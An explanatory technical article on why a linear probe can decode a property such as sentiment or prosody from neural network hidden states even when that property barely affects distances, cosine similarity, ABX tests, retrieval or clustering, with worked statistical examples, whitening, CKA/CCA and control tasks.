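# Probing classifiers versus distance-based evaluation: why information can exist in a neural representation without being prominent in its geometry

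## Hidden states, probes and distances

Neural networks that handle text, images or speech turn every input into long lists of numbers. To learn what these numbers record, researchers can train a small classifier, called a probing classifier or probe, to predict a property of the input from them. They can also measure the distances between the lists and check whether inputs that share the property are close together. The two methods often agree, but a probe can predict a property reliably even when that property has almost no effect on the distances. The probe's score is then a poor guide to how a search engine or clustering program that relies on those distances will behave.

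A shop might let its staff search customer reviews by meaning. A text embedding model, a network that turns a whole text into one vector, processes every review in advance. When someone types "what do users dislike about this product", the model turns the question into a vector too, and the software returns the reviews whose vectors are nearest. According to *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind* (Moghadasi, 2026), even a state-of-the-art model will return reviews on the right topic with praise and complaints mixed together. Yet a simple classifier that Moghadasi trained on vectors from such models could tell positive sentences from negative ones, so the vectors do record whether the writer was pleased. The search goes wrong because it ranks reviews by distance, and topic affects the distances far more than the writer's opinion does.

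### One vector for a token, a frame or a whole text

Each layer of a neural network takes in numbers, transforms them and passes the result to the next layer. The numbers that a layer outputs for a given input are the network's hidden state at that layer, also called its representation of the input. A hidden state is a vector, or a point in a space with $d$ dimensions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, write it as $\mathrm{emb}(x) \in \mathbb{R}^d$ for an input $x$. The number $d$ is large, between 384 and 2,560 in the neural text models that Moghadasi examined. Training determines what each dimension represents, and a property such as sentiment is usually spread across many dimensions.

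Most networks produce many vectors for one input. A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces one vector per token. Image transformers do the same with small squares of the picture. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a size used in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021), divides into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. Speech is divided into frames, or short slices of audio. In the classical signal processing that Schatz, Peddinti and colleagues analysed in *Evaluating speech features with the Minimal-Pair ABX task*, a frame lasts 25 milliseconds and a new one starts every 10, so a second of speech gives about a hundred vectors. Self-supervised speech models such as HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, which learn from unlabelled audio, also turn a recording into a sequence of frame vectors.

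A search engine for reviews needs one vector per review, however long the review is. The commonest way to get it is mean pooling, which averages the vectors $\mathbf{x}_1, \dots, \mathbf{x}_n$ of all $n$ tokens:

$$\boldsymbol{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{x}_i$$

Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, adapted the language model BERT to produce sentence vectors. They tried mean pooling, taking the largest value in each dimension, and using only the vector of a special marker that BERT places in front of the text. They made the mean their default. Caron and colleagues add a comparable extra token to each image to gather information from all the squares. *Distance-to-Distance Ratio* (2026) describes another option, the vector of the marker that ends the text. In a model that reads from left to right, this is the only position at which the network has processed the whole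 text. The choice matters because averaging can destroy information before any probe or distance is applied.

### Training a linear probe

*Probing Classifiers*, a review by Belinkov (2021), traces probing to two 2015 papers, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed the same idea for image networks at about the same time, in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared their probes to thermometers because an experimenter can place them at many points in a network and take readings without disturbing it.

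Moghadasi's set-up shows how the procedure runs. The material consists of sentences from film reviews, each with a label, positive or negative. The experimenter first freezes the network, so that nothing in the later steps can change its weights. Each sentence then goes through the frozen network, and the experimenter stores the resulting vector $\mathbf{h}$ together with the sentence's label. Moghadasi used 4,000 sentences for training. On these pairs of vector and label the experimenter fits a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a sentence is positive as

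$$p(\text{positive} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}$ is a list of $d$ weights, one for each dimension of the vector, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting means adjusting $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ until the estimated probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. With more than two classes, each class gets its own list of weights. Alain and Bengio point out that fitting is a convex problem, so it cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally optimal.

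The experimenter then tests the fitted probe on sentences not used in the fitting, 872 of them in Moghadasi's case, and counts how often it gives the right label. A classifier with a thousand or more adjustable weights can fit a few hundred training labels perfectly even if they were assigned at random, so only new examples can show whether it has learned anything.

If the probe beats a suitable baseline on the held-out data, the property is decodable from the representation. The simplest baseline is to always guess the most frequent class. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, add that a linear probe tests specifically whether the property is linearly accessible. A probe with extra nonlinear layers can detect properties that a linear one misses, but it also makes it harder to tell whether the information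 was in the representation or the probe computed it.

The product $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}$ is the important part of the formula for the comparison with distances because it reduces a vector of a thousand numbers to one number, the vector's position along a single direction in the space. The labels determine that direction. Even large differences between two reviews in topic, length and style have no effect on the probe's output if they lie at right angles to $\mathbf{w}$.

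### Measuring closeness

A distance has no weights to fit. The Euclidean distance between two vectors $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ is the ordinary straight-line distance, extended to $d$ dimensions:

$$\lVert\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{v}\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{d}(u_j - v_j)^2}$$

Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the vectors and measures only the angle between them:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

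Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine similarity of 1 although they lie 5 units apart. For vectors of length 1, $\lVert\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{v}\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v})$, so ranking neighbours by Euclidean distance or by cosine similarity gives the same order. Many systems scale their vectors to length 1 for this reason.

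*High-Level Text Preprocessing for Semantic Similarity Analysis of Discursive Texts* (2026) notes that the cosine similarities of transformer sentence vectors often fall within a narrow band, because the vectors are not spread evenly over all directions. A similarity of 0.8 may therefore be typical for a model, so it has to be compared with the similarities of other pairs from the same model.

Both formulas add up contributions from every dimension, and neither uses labels. Any difference between two representations counts towards the distance, whether or not it relates to the property under study. Variation unrelated to that property is called nuisance variation. In a collection of reviews, it includes differences in the product, the length of the text and the writer's vocabulary. Distance-based evaluation covers any test that uses unmodified distances or cosine similarities, and four such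 tests matter here.

Nearest-neighbour classification is the distance-based test most similar to a probe. Caron and colleagues store a frozen network's vectors for all the training images, find the $k$ stored vectors nearest to a new image's vector, and predict the new image's label by a vote among those neighbours, giving nearer ones more weight. The test uses labels only in the vote, so they don't affect which images count as near.

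Retrieval ranks the whole collection by similarity to a query. The usual score is mean average precision (MAP). Suppose three reviews are relevant to a query and the ranking puts them in places 1, 3 and 4. The share of relevant results up to each of those places is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4, which averages 0.81. MAP is the mean of these averages over all queries, and a perfect ranking scores 1. To test for sentiment, Moghadasi uses each sentence in turn as the query and counts the other sentences with the same polarity as relevant. If half the sentences are positive, a random ranking scores about 0.5, so a MAP of 0.6 is only about 0.1 above chance.

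k-means clustering does without queries. The algorithm starts with $k$ provisional centres, assigns every vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of the vectors assigned to it, and repeats this until the assignments settle. The researcher then compares the clusters with the known labels. If sentiment dominated the distances, two clusters of reviews would come out as praise and complaints. If product type dominates, they might come out as kitchenware and headphones, which is a perfectly good clustering of those vectors and useless to someone who wanted to sort by opinion.

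In 1950, W. A. Munson and Mark B. Gardner of Bell Labs described the ABX test, in which a person hears sounds A, B and X and says whether X is more like A or B. Schatz and colleagues adapted this listening test to the representations used in speech technology. In one of their examples, A is the syllable "ba" and B is "ga", both from one speaker, while X is "ba" from another. The representation passes if X lies closer to A than to B despite the change of speaker. Because recordings can differ in length and tempo, the comparison uses dynamic time warping, an algorithm that finds the best alignment of two sequences and returns the distance between them under that alignment.

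Schatz and colleagues avoided trained classifiers because, they argued, a supervised classifier may be powerful enough to compensate for defects in the representation, such as noisy channels, that cause problems for any system that learns without labels. A probe is sensitive because it can ignore most of the vector, which also makes it a poor stand-in for systems that can't.

Standard practice uses both kinds of test together, which makes their differences easy to overlook. *MTEB* (2022), which introduced a widely used benchmark for text embedding models, includes classification, clustering and retrieval tasks. For classification, the benchmark trains a logistic regression on the vectors, so the task is in effect a linear probe. For clustering, it runs k-means on the vectors, with $k$ equal to the number of labels, and for retrieval it ranks documents by cosine similarity. A model can do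 well in one category and poorly in another without any inconsistency, and an average over the categories hides the difference.

### Existing and being prominent

Prosody is the stress, pitch and rhythm of speech, which distinguishes the noun "subject" from the verb in English and "mother" from "horse" in Mandarin. In *Prosodic ABX*, Sun, McIntosh and colleagues (2026) write that earlier probe studies had shown that speech models' representations contain information about prosody, "but not that it is prominent in representation space". A property is prominent when it visibly affects the distances between representations, relative to everything else that varies in the set being compared.

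Under the last part of that definition, prominence depends on the set of examples as well as the representation. In a collection of reviews covering everything from kettles to headphones, both product type and sentiment affect the distances. If the collection contains only reviews of a single kettle, much of the variation from product type disappears, so the same difference in sentiment accounts for a larger share of the remaining variation, though the network has not changed. The ABX test uses this effect deliberately. Its minimal pairs differ only in the contrast under study, so whatever A and B share cannot favor either one in the comparison. Probe scores also depend on the choice of data, as Belinkov stresses, and a result from either method holds for the examples used to obtain it.

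Prominence matters in practice because the systems people build on these vectors rely on distances, largely to save computing time. Reimers and Gurevych calculated that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences takes nearly 50 million runs of BERT if the network has to read every pair together, or about 65 hours on the graphics processor they had in mind. Turning all 10,000 sentences into vectors takes about five seconds, and computing the cosine similarities takes about a hundredth of a second more. Search, deduplication, recommendation and retrieval-augmented generation (in which a language model answers using documents found by a search) all depend on this saving.

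The search doesn't use a probe, because a probe needs labelled examples of one particular property and a search engine has to handle questions that nobody anticipated. A shop that knows it will want to sort by opinion can train a sentiment classifier and use it to filter search results. The good probe score is a sign that this would work, but not that unfiltered results will match the query in opinion.

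The same holds for speech. Developers often cluster the frame vectors of models like HuBERT and replace each frame with its cluster number, so that they can train language models directly from audio. Sun and colleagues say prominence is particularly important for clustering and for comparing utterances. If a difference in tone barely shifts the frame vectors, k-means may put two syllables that differ only in tone into the same clusters, and a language model trained on the cluster numbers can then tell "mother" from "horse" only by context. A probe on the original frame vectors could still separate the two tones.

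## The mathematics of a feature that is separable but barely affects distances

How much a probe and a distance can disagree depends on how far apart the classes lie and how much everything else varies. A simple statistical model quantifies both. Suppose half the vectors in a collection come from positive reviews and half from negative ones. The positive vectors scatter around a mean $\boldsymbol{\mu}_1$ and the negative ones around a mean $\boldsymbol{\mu}_0$, and $\boldsymbol{\delta} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_1 - \boldsymbol{\mu}_0$ is the difference between the means. The scatter comes from product type, text length and all other nuisance variation. Assume it is normally distributed with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ in both classes. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the variance of each dimension within a class, and the other entries hold the covariances between pairs of dimensions. Real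 hidden states fit this model only roughly, but it gives short formulas for both the probe and the distance.

### What a probe gains from the difference

A linear probe reduces a vector to the number $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}$. The class averages of this number lie $\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}$ apart, and within each class it has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\mathbf{w}^\top\Sigma\mathbf{w}}$. Since the classes are equally common, the best threshold is halfway between the averages. The probe then makes a mistake only when the scatter carries an example more than half the gap in the wrong direction, so its accuracy is

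$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}}{2\sqrt{\mathbf{w}^\top\Sigma\mathbf{w}}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. $\Phi(0)$ is 50%, $\Phi(1)$ is 84.1% and $\Phi(2)$ is 97.7%. Doubling $\mathbf{w}$ doubles both halves of the fraction, so only its direction matters. The best direction is $\Sigma^{-1}\boldsymbol{\delta}$, and putting it into the formula gives

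$$\text{best probe accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\boldsymbol{\delta}^\top\Sigma^{-1}\boldsymbol{\delta}}\right)$$

*Pivotal Estimation of Linear Discriminant Analysis in High Dimensions* (2023) states the same result as an error rate and notes that no classifier can achieve a lower one under these assumptions, so a nonlinear probe would not help.

If the dimensions are uncorrelated, $\boldsymbol{\delta}^\top\Sigma^{-1}\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is the sum of each dimension's squared difference in class means divided by its variance. A dimension on which the classes have the same mean contributes zero, however widely it varies.

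### What a distance gains from it

Two vectors from the same class differ only by their scatter. Their expected squared distance is $2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$, where the trace $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$ is the sum of the variances of all dimensions. For two vectors from different classes, the difference in means comes on top:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\mathbf{h}-\mathbf{h}'\rVert^2 = \begin{cases} 2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma & \text{same class} \\ 2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma + \lVert\boldsymbol{\delta}\rVert^2 & \text{different classes} \end{cases}$$

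Both expected distances include the sum of the variances that the probe's formula divides by, so every nuisance dimension makes them larger. With enough nuisance variation, $\lVert\boldsymbol{\delta}\rVert^2$ becomes negligible compared with that sum.

The between-class variance share is the fraction of the total variance that comes from the difference between the classes. Each class mean lies $\lVert\boldsymbol{\delta}\rVert/2$ from the overall mean, so this difference adds $\lVert\boldsymbol{\delta}\rVert^2/4$ to the total variance, and the share is $\frac{\lVert\boldsymbol{\delta}\rVert^2/4}{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma + \lVert\boldsymbol{\delta}\rVert^2/4}$. Moghadasi measured 2.4% to 6.7% for sentiment in four text encoders, using a slightly broader definition that counts all variance along the line through the two class means, including the scatter within each class.

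### A thousand dimensions

Suppose vectors have 1,000 uncorrelated dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1 within a class, and the class means differ by 4 on one dimension and are equal on the other 999. Then $\boldsymbol{\delta}^\top\Sigma^{-1}\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is 16, half its square root is 2, and the best linear probe is right 97.7% of the time. The expected squared distances are 2,000 within a class and 2,016 between classes, or distances of about 44.7 and 44.9. Between-class variance is 4/1,004, or 0.4%, of the total.

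Such a small difference raises the success rate of an ABX test only slightly above chance. A and X come from the same class and B from the other, and the test succeeds if $\lVert X-B\rVert^2$ exceeds $\lVert X-A\rVert^2$. The mean of $\lVert X-B\rVert^2 - \lVert X-A\rVert^2$ is 16. But each dimension also adds random variation, because A may happen to lie further from X than B does on that dimension. If values have a standard deviation of 1, the variance is 12 per dimension, or 12,000 over 1,000 dimensions. The class difference adds another 128, so the total standard deviation is about 110. A sum of so many independent terms is close to normally distributed, so the success rate is about $\Phi(16/110)$, or 56%, compared with 50% for guessing.

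*The Curse Revisited* (Vandaele, Kang and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this approximation. It holds for any noise with a symmetric distribution and moderate tails, and for normal noise it gives the same variance of 12,128. A search engine has a slightly easier task than ABX because it picks the closest of many vectors, and the very closest are slightly more likely to come from the right class. In a collection of 4,000 such vectors, the nearest neighbour shares the query's class about two times in three, which is still far below the probe's accuracy.

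If we change only the choice of triples, so that A, B and X have identical values on 900 of the nuisance dimensions, those dimensions no longer affect the comparison. The standard deviation drops to about 36, and ABX accuracy rises to about 67%. If the three items have identical values on all 999 nuisance dimensions, accuracy reaches 95%.

Speech researchers make this choice explicitly. In *fastabx* (2025), a software library for ABX tests, the "on" attribute is the one whose discrimination is being measured, and the "by" attributes are those that A, B and X share. The ZeroSpeech challenges, competitions in learning speech representations without labels, tested "on" phoneme and "by" context, so the neighbouring sounds were the same in all three items. Two ABX scores are comparable only if the tests held the same attributes constant.

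An ABX test on the probe's output $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}$ alone would score 95%, slightly less than the probe, because it compares three noisy values with one another and has no fixed threshold. This small loss comes from the ABX task itself, and the rest of the drop to 56% comes from the nuisance dimensions.

Classifying by distance is much more accurate when each class has several labelled examples to average. *Optimal properties of centroid-based classifiers for very high-dimensional data* (Hall and Pham, 2010) studies a classifier that measures the distance from a new vector to the mean, or centroid, of each class's labelled examples. With one example per class, this is the ABX comparison. Averaging $m$ examples divides the variance by $m$ but leaves the difference between the classes at 4. In the thousand-dimensional example, accuracy rises from 56% with one example per class to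 about 70% with ten, 91% with a hundred and 97% with a thousand. The paper shows that centroid classifiers, with a correction for unequal scatter, are optimal in very high dimensions and that nearest-neighbour classifiers are not.

They also found that a nearest-neighbour classifier can fail when one class has a larger variance than the other. With enough dimensions, it assigns every new vector to the class with the smaller variance once the difference in variance per dimension exceeds the squared difference in means per dimension. In the example, the squared difference in means is 16/1,000 per dimension, so variances of 1.02 and 1.00 would already differ enough to cause this failure.

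### Dilution and domination

In the thousand-dimensional example, many small, unrelated differences together dilute the class difference, though no single nuisance dimension has much effect. One large nuisance dimension can dilute it just as much. Suppose the vectors have just two dimensions. On one, the class means lie 4 apart, with a standard deviation of 1 as before. The other carries no information about the class and has a standard deviation of 50. When plotted, the classes form two long, thin, parallel streaks.

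The best probe is again right 97.7% of the time, because it can give the long axis zero weight. The expected squared distance is 5,002 within a class and 5,018 between classes. The class difference accounts for 0.16% of the variance, and ABX accuracy is less than half a percentage point above chance. k-means with two clusters would cut both streaks across the middle, because that reduces the average squared distance to the cluster centres by about 1,600, compared with about 4 for a cut between the classes.

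Nearest-neighbour classification, however, works much better under domination than under dilution. With 2,000 points per class, there are about 16 points of each class per unit of length near the middle of the streaks. A point's closest neighbours therefore lie well within the 4 units that separate the classes, and nearly all of them have the right label. In 1,000 evenly varying dimensions, no dataset of realistic size is dense enough for this. A representation can therefore have a good nearest-neighbour score even when clustering it produces groups that do not match the classes.

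Most real representations will lie between these extremes. For any covariance matrix, the mean and variance of the ABX comparison give

$$\text{ABX accuracy} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\lVert\boldsymbol{\delta}\rVert^2}{\sqrt{12\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2) + 8\,\boldsymbol{\delta}^\top\Sigma\boldsymbol{\delta}}}\right)$$

as long as no handful of dimensions dominates so completely that the normal approximation fails. For uncorrelated dimensions, $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)$ is the sum of the squared variances, so a few large variances count for far more than many small ones with the same total. The participation ratio, $R = (\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma)^2/\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)$, expresses this as an effective number of dimensions. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, describe it as a continuous counterpart to the rank of a matrix.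 It is 1,000 for a thousand equal dimensions and almost exactly 1 for the two streaks. For a property with a small variance share $s$, the formula reduces to roughly $\Phi(1.15\,s\sqrt{R})$.

Predicting ABX accuracy from a property's share of the variance also requires the effective number of dimensions. At a share of 4%, accuracy is about 93% if the nuisance variation is spread evenly over 1,000 dimensions, but about 58% if it is concentrated in the equivalent of 20. Moghadasi argues that a property with 4% of the variance cannot control cosine similarity, no matter how accurately a probe decodes it. This holds if a few strong directions, such as those for topic, make up most of the remaining variance, but it would fail if the representation varied evenly in all directions.

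Vandaele and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by adding noisy dimensions. As they do so, the neighbours become random if the gap between the squared distances grows more slowly than $\sqrt{d}$, and reliable if it grows faster. In many of the reliable cases, noise still makes up most of every distance. In simulations with 50 points in 10,000 dimensions, a clustering algorithm recovered two groups perfectly when the gap grew faster than this rate, and produced meaningless clusters when it grew more slowly. They concede that these conditions are hard to check in practice, because nobody knows in advance which dimensions are irrelevant.

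### Whitening, and why it needs help from labels

When the directions that vary most dominate distances, one possible remedy is to shrink them, which requires no labels. Whitening rescales all directions at once. *Whitening and second order optimization both make information in the dataset unusable* (2020) defines it as a linear transformation that sets every non-zero eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix to 1.

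In the two-dimensional example, the class dimension has a total variance of 5, with 1 from scatter within each class and 4 from the difference between the classes. The nuisance dimension has a variance of 2,500. Whitening divides the class dimension by $\sqrt{5}$ and the nuisance dimension by 50. The class means are then 1.79 apart, the nuisance dimension has a standard deviation of 1, and ABX accuracy rises from 50% to about 83%.

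In the thousand-dimensional example, the nuisance dimensions already have a variance of 1, so whitening does not change them. It shrinks only the dimension with the class difference, and ABX accuracy falls from 56% to 51%.

| Example | Best linear probe | Between-class variance share | ABX accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 dimensions, equal scatter | 97.7% | 0.4% | 56% |
| The same after whitening | 97.7% | 0.08% | 51% |
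| 2 dimensions, one with a standard deviation of 50 | 97.7% | 0.16% | 50% |
| The same after whitening | 97.7% | 40% | 83% |

After whitening, each of the $d$ directions holds $1/d$ of the variance, so a property that separates two classes along one direction can account for at most $1/d$ of the total. That is half in two dimensions and 0.1% in a thousand. Whitening raises a direction's share if it was below $1/d$ and lowers it if it was above.

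Enlarging the right direction works far better. Multiplying the class dimension of the thousand-dimensional example by ten raises ABX accuracy from 56% to more than 94%. But an engineer has to know which direction to enlarge. In this example, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, could identify it without labels because its variance is 5 and every other dimension has a variance of 1. If fifty nuisance dimensions also had a variance of 5, the covariance matrix would not distinguish the class dimension from them, and finding it would require labels.

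*When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) found this pattern in the hidden states of three language models conditioned on different personas. Restricting the vectors to ten dimensions chosen using labels improved nearest-neighbour classification by 0.105 to 0.138, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using ten dimensions chosen by PCA did not consistently improve it.

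### What a linear map changes

The probe's accuracy is 97.7% in every row of the table, and this is no coincidence. Take any invertible matrix $A$ and replace every representation $\mathbf{h}$ with $A\mathbf{h}$. The map may stretch some directions a thousandfold and squeeze others. A probe with weights $(A^{-1})^\top\mathbf{w}$ then produces exactly the old output, because

$$\left((A^{-1})^\top\mathbf{w}\right)\cdot(A\mathbf{h}) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}$$

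After an invertible linear map is applied to the representation, refitting a linear probe gives weights that compensate for the map, so the accuracy stays the same. Whitening and multiplying a dimension by ten are both examples of such maps.

Distance rankings are much more fragile and in general survive only rotation, reflection, translation and uniform scaling. In *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding*, Arias-Castro (2015) proved that, for points that densely fill a connected region, any map that preserves every judgement of the form "x is closer to y than to z" must be a combination of those four operations. With a finite set of vectors, a slight stretch may not reverse any ranking, but a strong one will. Cosine similarity is also sensitive to translation, because adding the same vector to every representation changes the angles between them.

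Later layers of a network can compensate for a linear map as easily as a probe can. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) explains that transforming a layer's output by $A$ and the next layer's weights by the inverse of $A$ leaves the network's function unchanged. Two networks can therefore behave identically on every input yet give different nearest neighbours.

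The scale of a direction is not arbitrary. Kornblith and colleagues point out that networks trained from different random starting weights develop similar large principal components, and therefore similar Euclidean distances, which depend mainly on those components. They also proved that any similarity measure unaffected by invertible linear maps gives the same result for every full-rank representation with at least as many dimensions as there are examples. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of similarity measures, describes this as the main objection to ignoring linear maps.

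In practice, most probes are also somewhat sensitive to scale because they are trained with an L2 penalty, a term that grows with the sum of the squared weights and discourages large ones. If a class dimension shrinks to a hundredth of its size, the probe needs a weight 100 times as large to compensate, and the penalty on that weight is 10,000 times as high. *Fitted value shrinkage* (2023) notes that invertible linear maps change the predictions of the usual penalised methods but not those of ordinary least squares. According to *Ridge Regularization* (2020), the penalty shrinks the coefficients most along the smallest principal components.

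Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect even without a penalty, because training learns first along the directions of greatest variance. *Whitening and second order optimization both make information in the dataset unusable* found that whitening the training data can prevent some networks from generalising at all. Moghadasi divided each dimension by its standard deviation before fitting penalised probes, which removes the effect of scale for single dimensions but not for directions that run across many of them. A probe with a strong penalty may miss a property with a very small share of the variance, so its score can reflect prominence as well as decodability.

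### Two similarity measures as averages over probes

The penalty also connects probes with measures for comparing whole networks. Two common ones are centered kernel alignment (CKA) and canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CKA compares the pattern of similarities among inputs across two networks. CCA looks for pairs of directions, one in each network, whose values correlate as strongly as possible. A linear map that stretches some directions more than others changes CKA but not CCA. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams showed that both measures can be derived from linear decoders, which predict numerical values rather than the labels a classifier predicts.

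Let $X$ be a matrix with one row for each of $M$ inputs and one column for each dimension, shifted so that every column averages zero. Let $\mathbf{z}$ be a list of $M$ target values. Harvey and colleagues choose the decoder's weights to maximise

$$\frac{1}{M}\mathbf{z}^\top X\mathbf{w} - \frac{1}{2}\mathbf{w}^\top G\,\mathbf{w}$$

The first term rewards agreement between the decoder's output $X\mathbf{w}$ and the targets. The second term is a penalty, and the matrix $G$ determines which weights are penalized most. A second network, with matrix $Y$, has its own decoder for the same targets. The inner product of the two outputs measures how well the decoders agree. This agreement is then averaged over random targets whose values have equal variance and are uncorrelated across inputs.

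If $G$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, the penalty depends on the size of the weights. Low-variance directions need large weights, so they contribute little, and the average, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, is linear CKA. If $G$ is the covariance matrix of the representation, the penalty depends on the variance of the decoder's output. The variance along a direction then doesn't affect how much it contributes, and the average is the mean squared correlation from CCA. Adding the two penalties gives ridge regression, the standard L2-penalised form of linear regression, and the resulting measure lies between the other two.

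In the two-streak example, suppose a second network has the same nuisance dimension, with its standard deviation of 50, but unrelated noise of equal variance in place of the class dimension. A probe's accuracy on the class would drop from 97.7% to chance, yet CKA between the networks is above 0.9999. The CCA score is 0.5 because one of the two directions has no counterpart. In the thousand-dimensional example, the same replacement leaves CKA at 0.98 and CCA at 0.999 because the class is only one of the thousand directions. Both measures average over all possible targets, so neither can replace a probe for a particular property.

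Harvey and colleagues also examined the Procrustes distance, which rotates and reflects one set of vectors to fit another as closely as possible and measures the remaining mismatch. If this distance is small for suitably normalised representations, decoders on the two networks must agree well on average. But decoders can also agree well when the distance is large, if the networks differ in many dimensions at once. These results are for linear regression with random targets, so they do not carry over directly to a classifier trained on sentiment or tone.

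Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, found the same one-way relation in an experiment. They made 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 trained image models. For each pair, they trained a map from one layer's representation to the other's and tested whether the second network could still classify images using the mapped representation. Layers with nearly identical geometry could almost always replace each other, but many layers with quite different geometry could too.

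### When neighbours succeed and a linear probe fails

All the examples so far have classes with different means. When the means are the same, a distance-based method can outperform a linear probe. For example, "unpredictable" is praise for a thriller but a complaint about a car's steering. Suppose a representation has one dimension for the product, film or car, and another for whether the reviewer called it predictable. Positive reviews form two tight clusters, unpredictable films and predictable cars, at opposite corners of a square. Negative reviews occupy the other two corners. This arrangement is called XOR, or exclusive or.

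Both classes have their mean at the centre of the square, so $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is zero. Logistic regression does no better than chance, and no straight line correctly classifies more than three of the four corners. Yet every review's nearest neighbours belong to its own cluster and have the same polarity, so nearest-neighbour classification is nearly perfect. A probe with a nonlinear layer would also succeed.

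Other distance-based tests do worse. In an ABX test with random triples, A comes from X's own cluster half the time and from the opposite corner otherwise. B always comes from an adjacent corner, which is farther from X than its own cluster but closer than the opposite corner, so the test succeeds exactly half the time. Retrieval does somewhat better, with a MAP of 0.71 compared with 0.5 for a random ranking, because the first quarter of each ranking is entirely correct and the next half entirely wrong. k-means recovers the four groups when set to four clusters. When set to two, it merges adjacent corners, so each cluster is half praise and half complaint.

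## What a high probe score establishes

When a linear probe accurately predicts a property of new examples, a researcher may conclude that the property is decodable, that it is easily accessible, or that the network uses it. A property is decodable if some trained probe merely beats a baseline at predicting it. It is easily accessible if a simple probe can learn to predict it from few examples. The network uses it if later layers read it and the output depends on it. Lee and colleagues complain that research on linear representations often confuses decodability with use. None of the three claims concerns distances, so all three can be true of a property that isn't prominent in the geometry.

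A score also depends on how the researcher defines the property. Lee and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a network trained on Othello games. Linear probes that predicted whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62% to 75% of the time. Accuracy reached 99% when the probes instead predicted whether the piece belonged to the current player or the opponent. A piece's colour can be worked out from its owner and whose turn it is, but doing so requires an XOR, which linear probes handle badly, so a low score is weak evidence that information is missing.

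### Accuracy that comes from the probe

A high score can also mislead, because a probe with enough weights can separate classes that have nothing to do with the representation. In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how often this happens when $N$ points are labelled by coin toss. He counted the labellings, $C(N, D)$, that a linear boundary can separate, where $D$ is the number of values the probe can adjust. A linear probe with a constant has $D = d + 1$ for a $d$-dimensional representation. The count assumes that the points have no accidental alignments, such as three points on one line in a plane.

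His argument adds one point at a time. Every separable labelling of the old points extends to at least one separable labelling of the new set. It extends to two if a separating boundary can pass exactly through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a point uses up one adjustable value, so $C(N+1, D) = C(N, D) + C(N, D-1)$. Solving this and dividing by the number of possible labellings gives

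$$P(\text{separable}) = \frac{1}{2^{N-1}}\sum_{k=0}^{D-1}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

This is the chance that $N-1$ coin tosses give fewer than $D$ heads. It equals 1 up to $N = D$ and one half at $N = 2D$. With 768 dimensions, a linear probe can fit any labelling of 769 points, 84% of random labellings of 1,500 points, 6% of those of 1,600 points and practically none of those of 2,000. For Moghadasi's 4,000 training sentences, a linear probe can fit almost no random labellings in the smallest model, which has 384 dimensions, but almost all of them in the largest, which has 2,560.

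Held-out examples reveal this kind of fit, but they don't reveal whether a probe has memorised words. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe can memorise each word's tag and apply it when the same word appears in the test sentences.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They created a control task by drawing a random tag for each word in the vocabulary, with the same frequencies as the real tags, and relabelling the whole corpus. "Walk", for example, might be tagged as a preposition wherever it appears. A probe can succeed on this task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. They trained the probes on vectors from the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, using 39,832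 sentences and 45 possible tags.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

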